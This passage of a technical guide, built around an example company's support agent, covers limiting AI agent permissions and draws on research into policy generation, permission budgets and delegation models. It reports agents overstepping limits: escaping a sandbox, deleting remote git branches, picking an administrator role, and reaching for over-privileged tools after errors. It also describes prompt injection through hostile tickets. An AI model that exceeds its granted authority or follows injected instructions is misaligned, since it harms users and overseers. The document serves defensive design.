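Better models weaken the practical case for this but do not remove it. Mellafe Zuvic cites tests in which hostile text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials and 15 leading models in 19%, though one of the leading models never did. A perfect score in one set of tests does not guarantee that a model will refuse the action when it reads the next ticket, and the attacker can keep rewriting the text. Surapani and colleagues treat training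 as a useful first filter that reduces the number of bad requests, but they place the binding decision elsewhere.

Infrastructure can enforce only what somebody can write down as a rule. The ledger service can check that a refund is under $50 and that Dana approved it, but not whether the customer's complaint is true. Dantuluri and Sundi define the confused deputy as an agent that uses its legitimate authority for an attacker's purpose, and report that their broker blocks it. The broker can do so only if the token excludes the attacker's request. If Acme let pay5 issue refunds under $50 without approval, an attacker could still use a hostile ticket to obtain one, because the refund would pass every check.

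So the argument holds for the outer limit on an agent's authority, but somebody still has to use judgement inside that limit. Acme can let pay5's model refuse a refund that the rules allow, because a wrong refusal only sends the customer back to Dana, but it should not let the model approve one that the rules forbid.

NATS permissions restrict only traffic that passes through NATS, so Acme should also block triage7's other network connections, especially any direct connection to the ledger's database. AGNTCY points to an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents with a legitimate task left their sandbox and reached outside systems.

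## Deciding how much authority a task needs

Acme's issuer intersects the limits set by the user, role, workspace and task, so it needs a list for each. It can look up what Dana may do, what a triager may do and what belongs to billing, but it has to estimate what a task needs.

Suppose Dana asks triage7 to draft a reply to ticket 8841, in which a customer says Acme charged her twice. triage7 has to read the ticket, look up her ledger record and write a draft. Acme could arrive at that list in four ways:

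| Source of the estimate | What triage7 would receive | When it is too wide | When it is too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes a fixed role | All new tickets, all ledger lookups and its own drafts | The task is to sort tickets by language, which needs no lookup | The complaint involves a record that nobody thought of |
| Logs of past runs | Whatever triage7 used last month | triage7 used something it did not need | A legitimate need comes up once a year |
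| Software derives a policy from the request | Ticket 8841, one customer's record and one draft | The software misreads the request, or hostile text influences it | The customer turns out to have a second account |
| The agent asks for more | Ticket 8841, then a lookup if somebody approves it | The reviewer approves without reading | The request arrives at 3 a.m. |

### Roles that people write

triage7's current list is a fixed role. It is easy to check and no model can change it, but its author has to cover every task a triager might get, so most tasks use only part of it.

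*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites two measurements of excess permissions. A 2022 study found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's 2023 analysis of cloud systems found that identities used only 1% of their permissions. Neither measured AI agents. In the paper's example, a user gives a coding agent a common type of GitHub token, which lets it use some 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would suit that task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

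*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's March 2026 post about its coding agent, describes an incident in which one of the company's agents deleted remote git branches (separate lines of work on a project's code) after misinterpreting an instruction. In an example adapted from Anthropic's log of agent incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" and may have meant only those on the user's own machine. The agent also had permission to delete branches in the remote repository, and did so. Anthropic does not report how many branches it lost or whether it recovered them. If the agent had lacked permission to delete remote branches, the same misunderstanding would have produced an error message.

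### Logs of past runs

Acme can compare the permissions triage7 has with the ones it uses. The server's violation log records only refused attempts, so Acme would count successful requests in the ledger's and helpdesk's own logs. If triage7 has been allowed to list invoices since spring and has never done so, Acme can probably remove that permission.

A month of logs can easily miss a rare need, such as the tax statements that customers request every January. The logs can also make unnecessary access look necessary, for example if triage7 looked up every customer while sorting tickets by language. Requests from a hijacked agent would count as use too.

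Parkinson and colleagues therefore leave the decision to the agent's owner. In their proposal, an agent has a small permanent set of permissions and borrows any others, and an audit counts how often it borrows each one. If triage7 borrowed the same permission in, say, 15 of its last 20 tasks, the audit would propose making it permanent. It would also propose removing permanent permissions that triage7 had stopped using. Frequent use shows that the work needs a permission, but the owner still has to judge whether the agent can safely hold it permanently.

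### Progent

Progent, a research system from Berkeley and two other universities, writes a new policy for each request. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy as a list of rules about tools and the values an agent may pass to them. The current version of the paper dates from May 2026. For ticket 8841, the first policy might be:

```
allow read_ticket      when ticket == 8841
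allow lookup_customer  for any customer
allow write_draft      when ticket == 8841
```

The system then works like this:

1. A language model reads Dana's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the policy. A rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. If no rule matches, the code blocks the call and tells the agent why.
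3. After each call, a model decides whether the policy may need to change. It sees the request and the call but not the result, which may contain hostile text.
4. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, compares the two policies. Progent applies the new one at once if it allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval.

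Progent accepts a new policy automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows. Once triage7 has read the ticket, the model can limit lookups to customer `c-5512` without approval. If the ticket leads the model to add refunds, the solver detects the addition and Progent requires approval. Changing `c-5512` to another customer also needs approval, because the new policy would allow a lookup that the old one blocked.

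Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the data, and on a similar benchmark called ASB. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Test | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, every expansion approved automatically | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, first policy never updated | 39.9% | 2.5% |
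| AgentDojo, GPT-4o, a person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| ASB, GPT-4o, every expansion approved automatically | 70.3% | 3.9% |

Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it saw any hostile text. The main tests used an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, resisted most attacks even without Progent, so there were fewer left for Progent to stop.

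Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Shi and colleagues give no figure for the delay, but after every tool call the model has to check whether the policy may need to change and, if so, write an update.

The AgentDojo result provides little evidence about limits on reading, which matter most for triage7, because a standing policy let agents use all non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. The study also excluded two attacks in which hostile text steers an agent towards a different hotel. An agent allowed to book hotels can book the wrong one within its permissions, just as triage7 can look up the wrong customer.

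*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), published two months before the current version of Progent, warned that hostile tool results could lead the update step to relax the policy. The approval rule now prevents this if the reviewer refuses the change, but it cannot correct a first policy that was too broad. Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, as it is when Dana types it. But if an overnight job passed the whole ticket to Progent as the request, the customer's text would influence the policy. Surapani and colleagues identify the same weakness in PAuth, another system that derives permissions from a written task.

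### Conseca and MiniScope

Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian presented in 2025, also has a language model write a policy for each task. According to Zhou and Zhang, it uses only context that somebody has designated as trusted. For ticket 8841, Acme might include Dana's request, the ticket number and the customer's ID from the helpdesk, but not the text the customer wrote. A hostile line in the ticket then couldn't widen the policy. But the policy could be too narrow if the ticket mentions a second account that triage7 has to look up.

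Shi and colleagues object that Conseca has no deterministic check on the policies its model writes. They did not test Conseca, so their results do not show which system blocks more attacks or completes more tasks.

A model can choose more authority than a task needs even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked the company's agent to set up read-only access to billing. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check blocked the choice.

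MiniScope, a 2025 system by Zhu and colleagues, calculates permissions instead of asking a model to write them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes the method. MiniScope starts from the agent's proposed plan and the service's OAuth scopes, which are named permissions such as "read mail". It works out which scopes contain others, assigns weights, and uses an integer program, a standard optimisation method, to choose among them. Suppose lookups and drafts each have a weight of 1 and full access to billing has a weight of 9. A plan to look up a customer and write a draft needs either the two narrow scopes, with a total weight of 2, or full access, so MiniScope would choose the narrow scopes.

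The permissions calculated for a task depend on the plan. If triage7's plan includes an unnecessary search of all invoices, the calculation will find the narrowest permission that allows the search, but won't detect that the search is unnecessary. Zhou and Zhang add that MiniScope, like x1agent's sidecar, keeps reusable credentials away from the agent.

There may also be no single smallest set of permissions. triage7 could confirm a double charge from the customer's full ledger record, which reveals a lot about one person, or from a list of all card payments that day, which reveals a little about everyone who paid by card. Neither contains the other, so somebody has to decide which disclosure is worse and weight the permissions accordingly. *Incomparable Minima* points out that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether its optimum is unique.

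### Elastic least privilege

Acme could give triage7 very little authority at first and let it request more, instead of estimating everything it needs in advance. The Model Context Protocol already recommends that programs start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent borrows each extra permission and uses up part of a budget to get it.

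The owner sets a permanent baseline and an outer limit on what the agent can borrow. The organisation also sets a ceiling, a rule about combinations that no agent may hold. In the paper's main example, an agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. While an agent holds extra permissions, it pays for them by the minute:

**cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w)**

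- w is the power of each borrowed permission: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time.
- s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third.

Customer tickets are untrusted input and ledger records are sensitive, so for triage7 s would be 3. A lookup is a read, so borrowing that permission would use 3 units a minute. In the paper's example, the budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. In the same example, an agent may hold read access for up to an hour and write access for up to 20 minutes, and it sees how many units a permission uses per minute before it chooses a tool.

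triage7 could never look up a customer and also send her the reply itself, even after returning the lookup permission, because the system remembers what a session has held. Dana would have to send it. This depends on correct labels. If Acme labelled drafts for Dana as a way to change something, triage7 could not even write one after a lookup.

With the paper's example settings, if triage7 borrowed the lookup permission every three minutes just to work through the morning's tickets, it would eventually pay about four and a half times the normal price. Acme should put permissions that almost every ticket needs in the baseline and reserve borrowing for exceptions.

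Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack on a coding agent in which the agent asked to read one private repository per minute. It gained access to eight before the budget blocked the ninth, and it kept access to each for 11 to 18 minutes. The ceiling stopped it from publishing their contents. The simulation illustrates the rules using chosen numbers and no real agent, so it does not show how many legitimate tasks would fail or slow down. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds, so an hourly budget offers little protection if one lookup is enough to do the damage.

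### What a 93% approval rate shows

Progent and elastic least privilege both send some requests to a person. Parkinson and colleagues doubt that people review such requests carefully. They cite a figure from Anthropic's March post, in which the company reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By default, Claude Code showed these prompts before it ran commands or changed files. The post gives no sample size, period or method for the figure.

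A careful reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if 93% of them were safe, so the approval rate does not show that users were careless. Measuring carelessness requires knowing which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic published such a test in August, along with a newer approval rate of 97%. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

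This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support making auto mode the default. In the March post, auto mode had missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. However, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests asking Dana to approve a plan for the ticket once, rather than each lookup.

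### What agents do when they have a choice

However Acme makes its estimate, triage7 may have more than one way to do a task. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested which tools agents choose. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent one task and six tools that can complete it: three ordinary tools and three with more authority than the task needs. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database.

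The agent has five turns, and its first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The study counts a scenario against the agent if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Two AI models and then human reviewers checked that every tool was sufficient. The human reviewers also discarded scenarios where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

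Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a high-privilege tool first in only five scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce excessive tool choices. It cut one small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of excessive tool choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27%.

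The study's measure misses some excessive choices. Every ordinary tool works on the second try, so an agent that tries each one once and then uses a high-privilege tool has still taken authority it didn't need. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran all 544 scenarios on eight models and counted these cases too. They also tested two remedies: an instruction to use the least privilege, and a label on every tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The table compares the five larger models with neither remedy and with both:

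| Model | Used a high-privilege tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% → 0.9% | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% → 1.7% | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

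Without the remedies, Kimi used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios, although the first column makes it look fairly careful. Claude rarely used one, mostly because it stopped and reported the errors, so it completed few tasks.

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of high-privilege tools. With labels, Qwen3.5 used one too early half as often, but its use of them at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. Labels with unrelated information, such as response times, did not help any model. GPT-5.2 and Claude completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone than with the instruction and labels together.

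This partly answers whether agents respond to visible costs, which the elastic proposal had left open. They do to some extent, but the experiment did not include a budget that runs out. Newer versions of GPT and Claude have since replaced those in both studies, and their rates may differ.

Acme should expect the same behaviour when the ledger is slow. A request that NATS refuses also ends in a timeout, so even a missing permission could lead triage7 to look for another route. If triage7 also had a tool for exporting the whole ledger, it might well use that tool. Telling it not to would help, but removing the tool is safer.

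### Testing the estimate on NATS

These studies limited or observed agents' calls to tools, which were often simulated, and none tested agents' permissions on a message bus. The runs by NATS by Example and hyperhive show that a NATS server enforces its permission lists, but they did not measure how often a narrow list stops an agent from finishing legitimate work or how much damage it prevents.

Acme can measure this for triage7 by replaying a few hundred old tickets on a test server, with some hostile ones added. Surapani and colleagues recommend measuring wrongly refused requests, the burden on users and the delay, as well as the attacks stopped. They also suggest limiting how much data a tool returns. triage7 needs only the customer's name and recent charges to answer ticket 8841, so the ledger service can leave out her address and card details.

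Acme should include tickets from January and other unusual periods, because tickets from an ordinary month may never require some rarely needed permissions. It should then remove one permission at a time and run the tickets again. If triage7 still completes all of them without that permission, Acme has good reason to revoke it.

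## Agent permissions compared with per-user access control

Acme could avoid most of this estimating and testing if triage7 simply used Dana's permissions, which Acme has already settled. Companies that run agents have three main arrangements to choose from:

- The agent has all its user's rights. When Dana asks, triage7 may do whatever Dana may do.
- The agent has rights of its own, whoever asks. triage7 may do what a billing triager may do.
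- The agent has only what both it and the user may do, which is the overlap that Acme's issuer computes.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call the first arrangement full delegation and equate it with impersonation. But full delegation doesn't require impersonation, because an agent can have all its user's rights and still appear in the logs under its own name.

### The same four cases

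Dana now shares triage7 with Lee, who is an editor in research. In billing, Lee can read tickets and write drafts but is not allowed to see the ledger.

| | The user's rights | The agent's own rights | Only what both may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket tells triage7 to issue a refund while it works for Dana | The ledger pays, because Dana may issue refunds | Refused, because a triager may not | Refused, because a triager may not |
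| Acme removes Dana from billing | triage7 can no longer work there for her | triage7 keeps its access, and Dana can use it until Acme blocks her requests too | triage7 can no longer work there for her |
| Dana and Lee share triage7 | Each gets their own rights, if triage7 uses the credential of whoever is asking | Lee can look up customers through triage7 | Dana gets lookups, and Lee gets only tickets and drafts |
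| A job runs at 3 a.m. with no user present | It needs somebody's stored credential, and then has all that person's rights | It runs with a triager's permissions | Refused, unless Acme makes a separate rule for it |

The result in the second row depends on Acme also closing connections that were open when Dana left. In the first row, the refund is blocked only because Acme kept the agent's own rights narrow. If the triager role included refunds, a hostile ticket could trigger one even while triage7 was working for Lee.

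When one user of a shared agent leaves, another may still need it. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that records delegations as a graph and revokes individual links. A shared agent stays available as long as another independent authorisation for it is valid.

### How three products handle it

Nexus, a filesystem that agents share, uses the first arrangement by default. According to Nexus' *Agent Permissions*, every agent has an owner and inherits all the owner's permissions. An agent called `alice_research` normally connects with Alice's own API key and adds its name in a header. The server then decides like this:

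1. It looks for a permission that somebody gave directly to the agent. If it finds one, it allows the request.
2. Otherwise, it looks up the agent's owner and allows the request if Alice may do the same thing.
3. If neither check succeeds, it refuses.

A direct permission can therefore add to Alice's rights, but no step in this sequence can remove any. The agent's name is also weak evidence of who is acting, because a hijacked program with Alice's key could omit the header and appear as Alice.

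If an agent inherits too many permissions, the Nexus documentation recommends giving it its own key and only direct permissions. But an example on the same page shows an agent with its own key still inheriting Alice's permissions, and the code there checks for a registered owner regardless of which key the agent used. This remedy is therefore worth testing before relying on it.

The *User Guide* for the newer Nexus keeps the owner's key as the default and adds two kinds of limit. An access manifest lists the tools and data an agent may use. A delegation from one agent to another can cover a single folder for a fixed time, 3,600 seconds in the example. The guide describes delegation as a way to narrow permissions between agents, so it limits a helper agent rather than the agent Alice started with.

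Employees build and share OpenAI's workspace agents in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes two ways to connect these agents to an app. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent logs in to the app as themselves. With an agent-owned account, everyone uses one shared connection.

If Acme built triage7 this way with end-user accounts, Dana and Lee would each get the access the app allows them. The builder can also make an app read-only for the agent or restrict its actions, for example by letting it email only addresses at one domain. Together, these limits come close to the third arrangement, because the app applies the user's rights and OpenAI's software applies the agent's. But the restrictions cover only what the agent requests. An agent that may not search email for the word "confidential" can still receive an email containing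 that word through a different search.

OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that the agent has to use shared connections in Slack because Slack cannot pause a run while each person logs in. Other non-interactive runs generally use shared connections too. Through a shared connection, Lee would get the same access as Dana. OpenAI tells builders to use a service account for shared connections, because connecting a personal account may expose that person's data to everyone who can use the agent. An administrator can decide which roles may publish agents with such connections.

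A shared connection could also let Dana keep asking about billing data after she leaves and loses her own billing account. If Acme gave her access to the agent only through a group, she loses that access when she leaves the group. But if somebody also invited her individually, she keeps it, because the highest level of access from any source applies.

By default, a workspace agent asks for approval before it changes anything through an app. A builder would presumably have to turn off this approval requirement for an overnight job's writes. A program can start an agent through OpenAI's API, but the API returns neither a run ID nor the agent's answer. Someone at Acme would have to get the answer from Agent Studio, where builders preview and run their agents.

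System Initiative makes software for managing cloud infrastructure. Its *Tenancy and Access Control* describes one permission system for people and AI agents, in which an agent's access token has the same limits as its user. This is the first arrangement, but user roles make it safer. According to the company's *Workspaces*, a collaborator can propose changes but not apply them, while an approver can approve and apply them. A hijacked agent with a collaborator's token could therefore only propose bad changes, while one with an approver's token could apply them.

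The user sets an expiry for each token, such as 48 hours or a year, and can revoke the token without losing her own access. Acme would have to check whether the product is still available, because the vendor's chief executive, Adam Jacob, said on RedMonk's *"Absolute AI Maximalist" Adam Jacob on Building Software That Builds Software* that he was now building a product called Swamp.

None of these products uses the third arrangement throughout, but the demonstration in Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) does. Bob, a user, has access to finance and admin documents, and the agent `summarizer-tech` has access to finance and engineering, so they overlap only on finance. Bob can open three of the five documents himself, including a public one, and two through the agent. A policy engine outside the agents makes these decisions and refuses any agent request not made on behalf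 of a user.

Developers should be careful about copying Red Hat's sample token. It puts the agent in `sub` and the user, Alice, in `act`. RFC 8693 does the reverse, so a service that follows the standard would treat the agent as the user.

### Access that the user lacks

The third row of the table contains a failure that needs no attacker. Suppose triage7 has its own permissions and Lee is curious about a customer:

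1. Lee asks triage7 what customer `c-5512` paid in September.
2. triage7 publishes a lookup, and the NATS server accepts it because lookups are on triage7's list.
3. The ledger service sends the record to triage7.
4. triage7 includes the amount in its answer to Lee.

The ledger would have rejected a direct request from Lee, but his request went through triage7 and did not identify him. The log records only an ordinary lookup by triage7. The broader the agent's permissions, the more it can reveal to users like Lee, who lack access themselves.

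In an example from Nexus' documentation that has the same effect, Alice may read a shared folder but not write to it. An administrator gives her agent permission to edit the folder. In the next command, a user with Alice's key adds `--agent-id alice_research`, and the write succeeds. Nothing in that command proves that the agent sent it, so Alice can apparently write to the folder herself by adding her agent's ID.

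Taking the overlap prevents this. One of Red Hat's agents, `reviewer-general`, has access to every department, but it cannot show Bob an HR document because Bob has no HR access.

An agent must have only the rights it shares with the person who is asking now. In Ibrahim and Li's model, an agent may view a folder if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and somebody who may view the folder has delegated to it. Under their published rules, that somebody need not be the person who is asking. If Dana and Lee had both delegated to triage7, then while working for Lee it could open a folder that only Dana may view. Acme could prevent this by giving triage7 a separate identity for each of them, or by including the person who is asking in every permission check.

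Even correct permissions do not control what the agent remembers. The result of a lookup that triage7 made for Dana in the morning could appear in its answer to Lee that afternoon. OpenAI keeps a separate memory for each user when an agent runs in ChatGPT, but one memory for each channel in Slack. Dana and Lee would therefore share the agent's memory in any Slack channel that includes them both.

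### The case for per-user access

Dana's manager at Acme has already approved her permissions, and the auditors know where to find them. If Acme restricts a disputed invoice to two other people, Dana loses access to it, and so does any agent that uses her permissions. If the agent triage7 had its own permission list, somebody would have to remember to update that list as well.

Departures are also simpler, because Acme removes Dana in one place and every agent that depends on her rights loses them. Nexus gives this and having no separate keys to manage as reasons for its default. Ibrahim and Li argue that nobody can list every action an agent might take, so an access system should reuse the rules an organisation already has.

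A single rule for all users of an agent also doesn't account for differences in their personal rights and choices. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a travel agent that may send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule would frustrate a customer who uses a specialist booking service, and it would be too loose for one who never wants to share the details.

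These are good reasons to make Dana's rights the upper limit for any agent that works for her, but weaker reasons to give the agent all of them. Her rights cover a whole job, including month-end work and the weeks when she stands in for a colleague, while handling ticket 8841 only requires reading one ticket, doing one lookup and writing one draft. A permission that Dana rarely uses does little harm while only she has it, but once triage7 has it too, an attacker can get triage7 to misuse it by sending a hostile ticket.

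Acme lets Dana issue refunds partly because it trusts her to decide when a customer should get one. Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026) argues that users mean to exercise their authority selectively, but an agent that inherits a user's permissions has that authority for every later task. In a related example, a support agent meant to issue small goodwill refunds has the permission `billing:write` because no narrower one exists. When a user asks it to refund a $10,000 order, it does so at once. An experienced employee with the same permission would probably check first.

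Auth0 sells access control for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, the example applies to any broad permission, whether the agent inherited it or received it directly.

### Objections to separate permissions

Separate permissions for agents mean more work, because somebody at Acme has to write triage7's list, review it and delete it when the agent is retired. Roles reduce this work, because one triager role can serve every workspace. Red Hat deploys the same summariser program once for HR and once for finance and engineering, and changes only the policy settings.

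Ibrahim and Li's overlay saves more work by deriving agents' access from the rules for people. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent starts a session in engineering. Until the hour ends, the agent can view an engineering folder because Bob can, although nobody wrote a permission for the agent. The overlay doesn't change people's own permissions. Ibrahim and Li tested its speed on large artificial sets of rules.

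The work is harder to avoid when users have to set the limits themselves. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. None of the 21 systems fully combined low user effort, formally defined policies and enforcement that does not depend on AI. The commercial agents tended either to ask users for frequent approvals or to leave decisions to an AI reviewer, with little transparency or control. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. A person who sets up an agent at home has no administrator to define its permissions, whereas an administrator at Acme can write the triager role once for everyone.

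The second objection is that an agent's permissions drift beyond what it needs. AWS warns that teams often add permissions after an access-denied error without checking whether the request fits the agent's job. Each addition looks minor, and no single review shows the total. Annual reviews, which companies often use for staff, are too slow because an agent's needs can change with every new tool or prompt. Drift is still common at level two of AWS's five-level maturity scale, where each agent already has its own role.

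Acme can require a reason and an expiry date for every addition, and periodically rerun its test on old tickets. Inheriting Dana's rights would not avoid drift, because people accumulate permissions too. The third arrangement limits the damage from both kinds of drift. If somebody mistakenly adds refunds to the triager role, triage7 still cannot issue a refund for Lee.

Narrow permissions sometimes block legitimate work. Bob can read the admin policies but `summarizer-tech` can't read them for him, so a summary that needs them will be incomplete. When triage7 is refused a lookup, the customer usually has to wait for Dana to do it, whereas a wrong refund loses money. The delay is worth accepting if refusals are rare. If they happen every hour, staff may give the agent their own logins, which would unintentionally return Acme to the first arrangement. Acme should therefore track how many legitimate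 tasks fail for lack of a permission and fix the common cases quickly.

### Users on NATS

NATS applies its permissions per user, which sounds like per-user access control. But a NATS user is the identity of a connection and need not correspond to a person. Acme could build any of the three arrangements with NATS users:

| triage7 connects as | Where the permission list comes from | Arrangement |
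|---|---|---|
| `dana` | Everything Dana may do | The user's rights |
| `triage7` | The triager role in billing | The agent's own rights |
| `triage7-dana` or `triage7-lee` | The overlap between the triager role and that person's rights | Only what both may do |

The server treats all of these names alike. If a helpdesk program serves 40 people over one connection, all 40 share one NATS user and one list of permissions. Removing Dana from the staff directory does not affect NATS unless the service that issues credentials checks the directory.

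In the third design, triage7 has one connection for Dana and another for Lee. Each connection needs its own inbox prefix, or Lee's could receive the ledger's replies to Dana's lookups. Acme's code also has to choose the connection based on the requester's verified identity. If the model chose, Lee could try to persuade it to use Dana's connection.

### When each arrangement is enough

An agent can reasonably have all its user's rights if it works for one person who is present, and it either reads only text that person trusts or cannot do anything serious without their confirmation. An agent that tidies Dana's own notes could meet these conditions, as could one that only proposes changes, such as an agent with a collaborator's token in System Initiative. triage7 does not meet them, because it reads text from strangers and would inherit Dana's right to issue refunds.

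An agent's own rights are enough if nobody can use the agent to get something they could not get themselves. In the notation used earlier, R ∩ W must lie inside U for every person who can give the agent work. A Slack channel open only to billing editors would meet this condition, but adding Lee would break it. Acme would have to recheck the condition whenever it changed the agent's permissions or somebody joined the channel.

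This arrangement also suits scheduled jobs, which have no user whose rights could limit them. AWS treats such jobs as a separate pattern from work on a person's behalf. But if triage7 looks up customers overnight and puts their payments in drafts that Lee can open, he can see ledger data after all. Acme has to restrict those drafts to people who may see the ledger.

When people with different rights share an agent, or when an agent reads untrusted text and can do something serious, Acme should allow only actions that both the agent's role and the requesting user's rights permit. This requires a reliable way to identify the person behind each request, and an agent role that leaves out dangerous actions even when every user may perform them. If Acme put refunds in the triager role, the agent could issue them when acting for Dana, because her rights also include refunds.

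During the day, triage7 should therefore use only the permissions that both it and the person asking have. For the overnight queue, Acme can register a separate identity, `triage7-night`, that reads new tickets, looks up customers and writes drafts that only Dana and others with ledger access can read. It accepts no requests from staff, and any refunds wait until Dana arrives.
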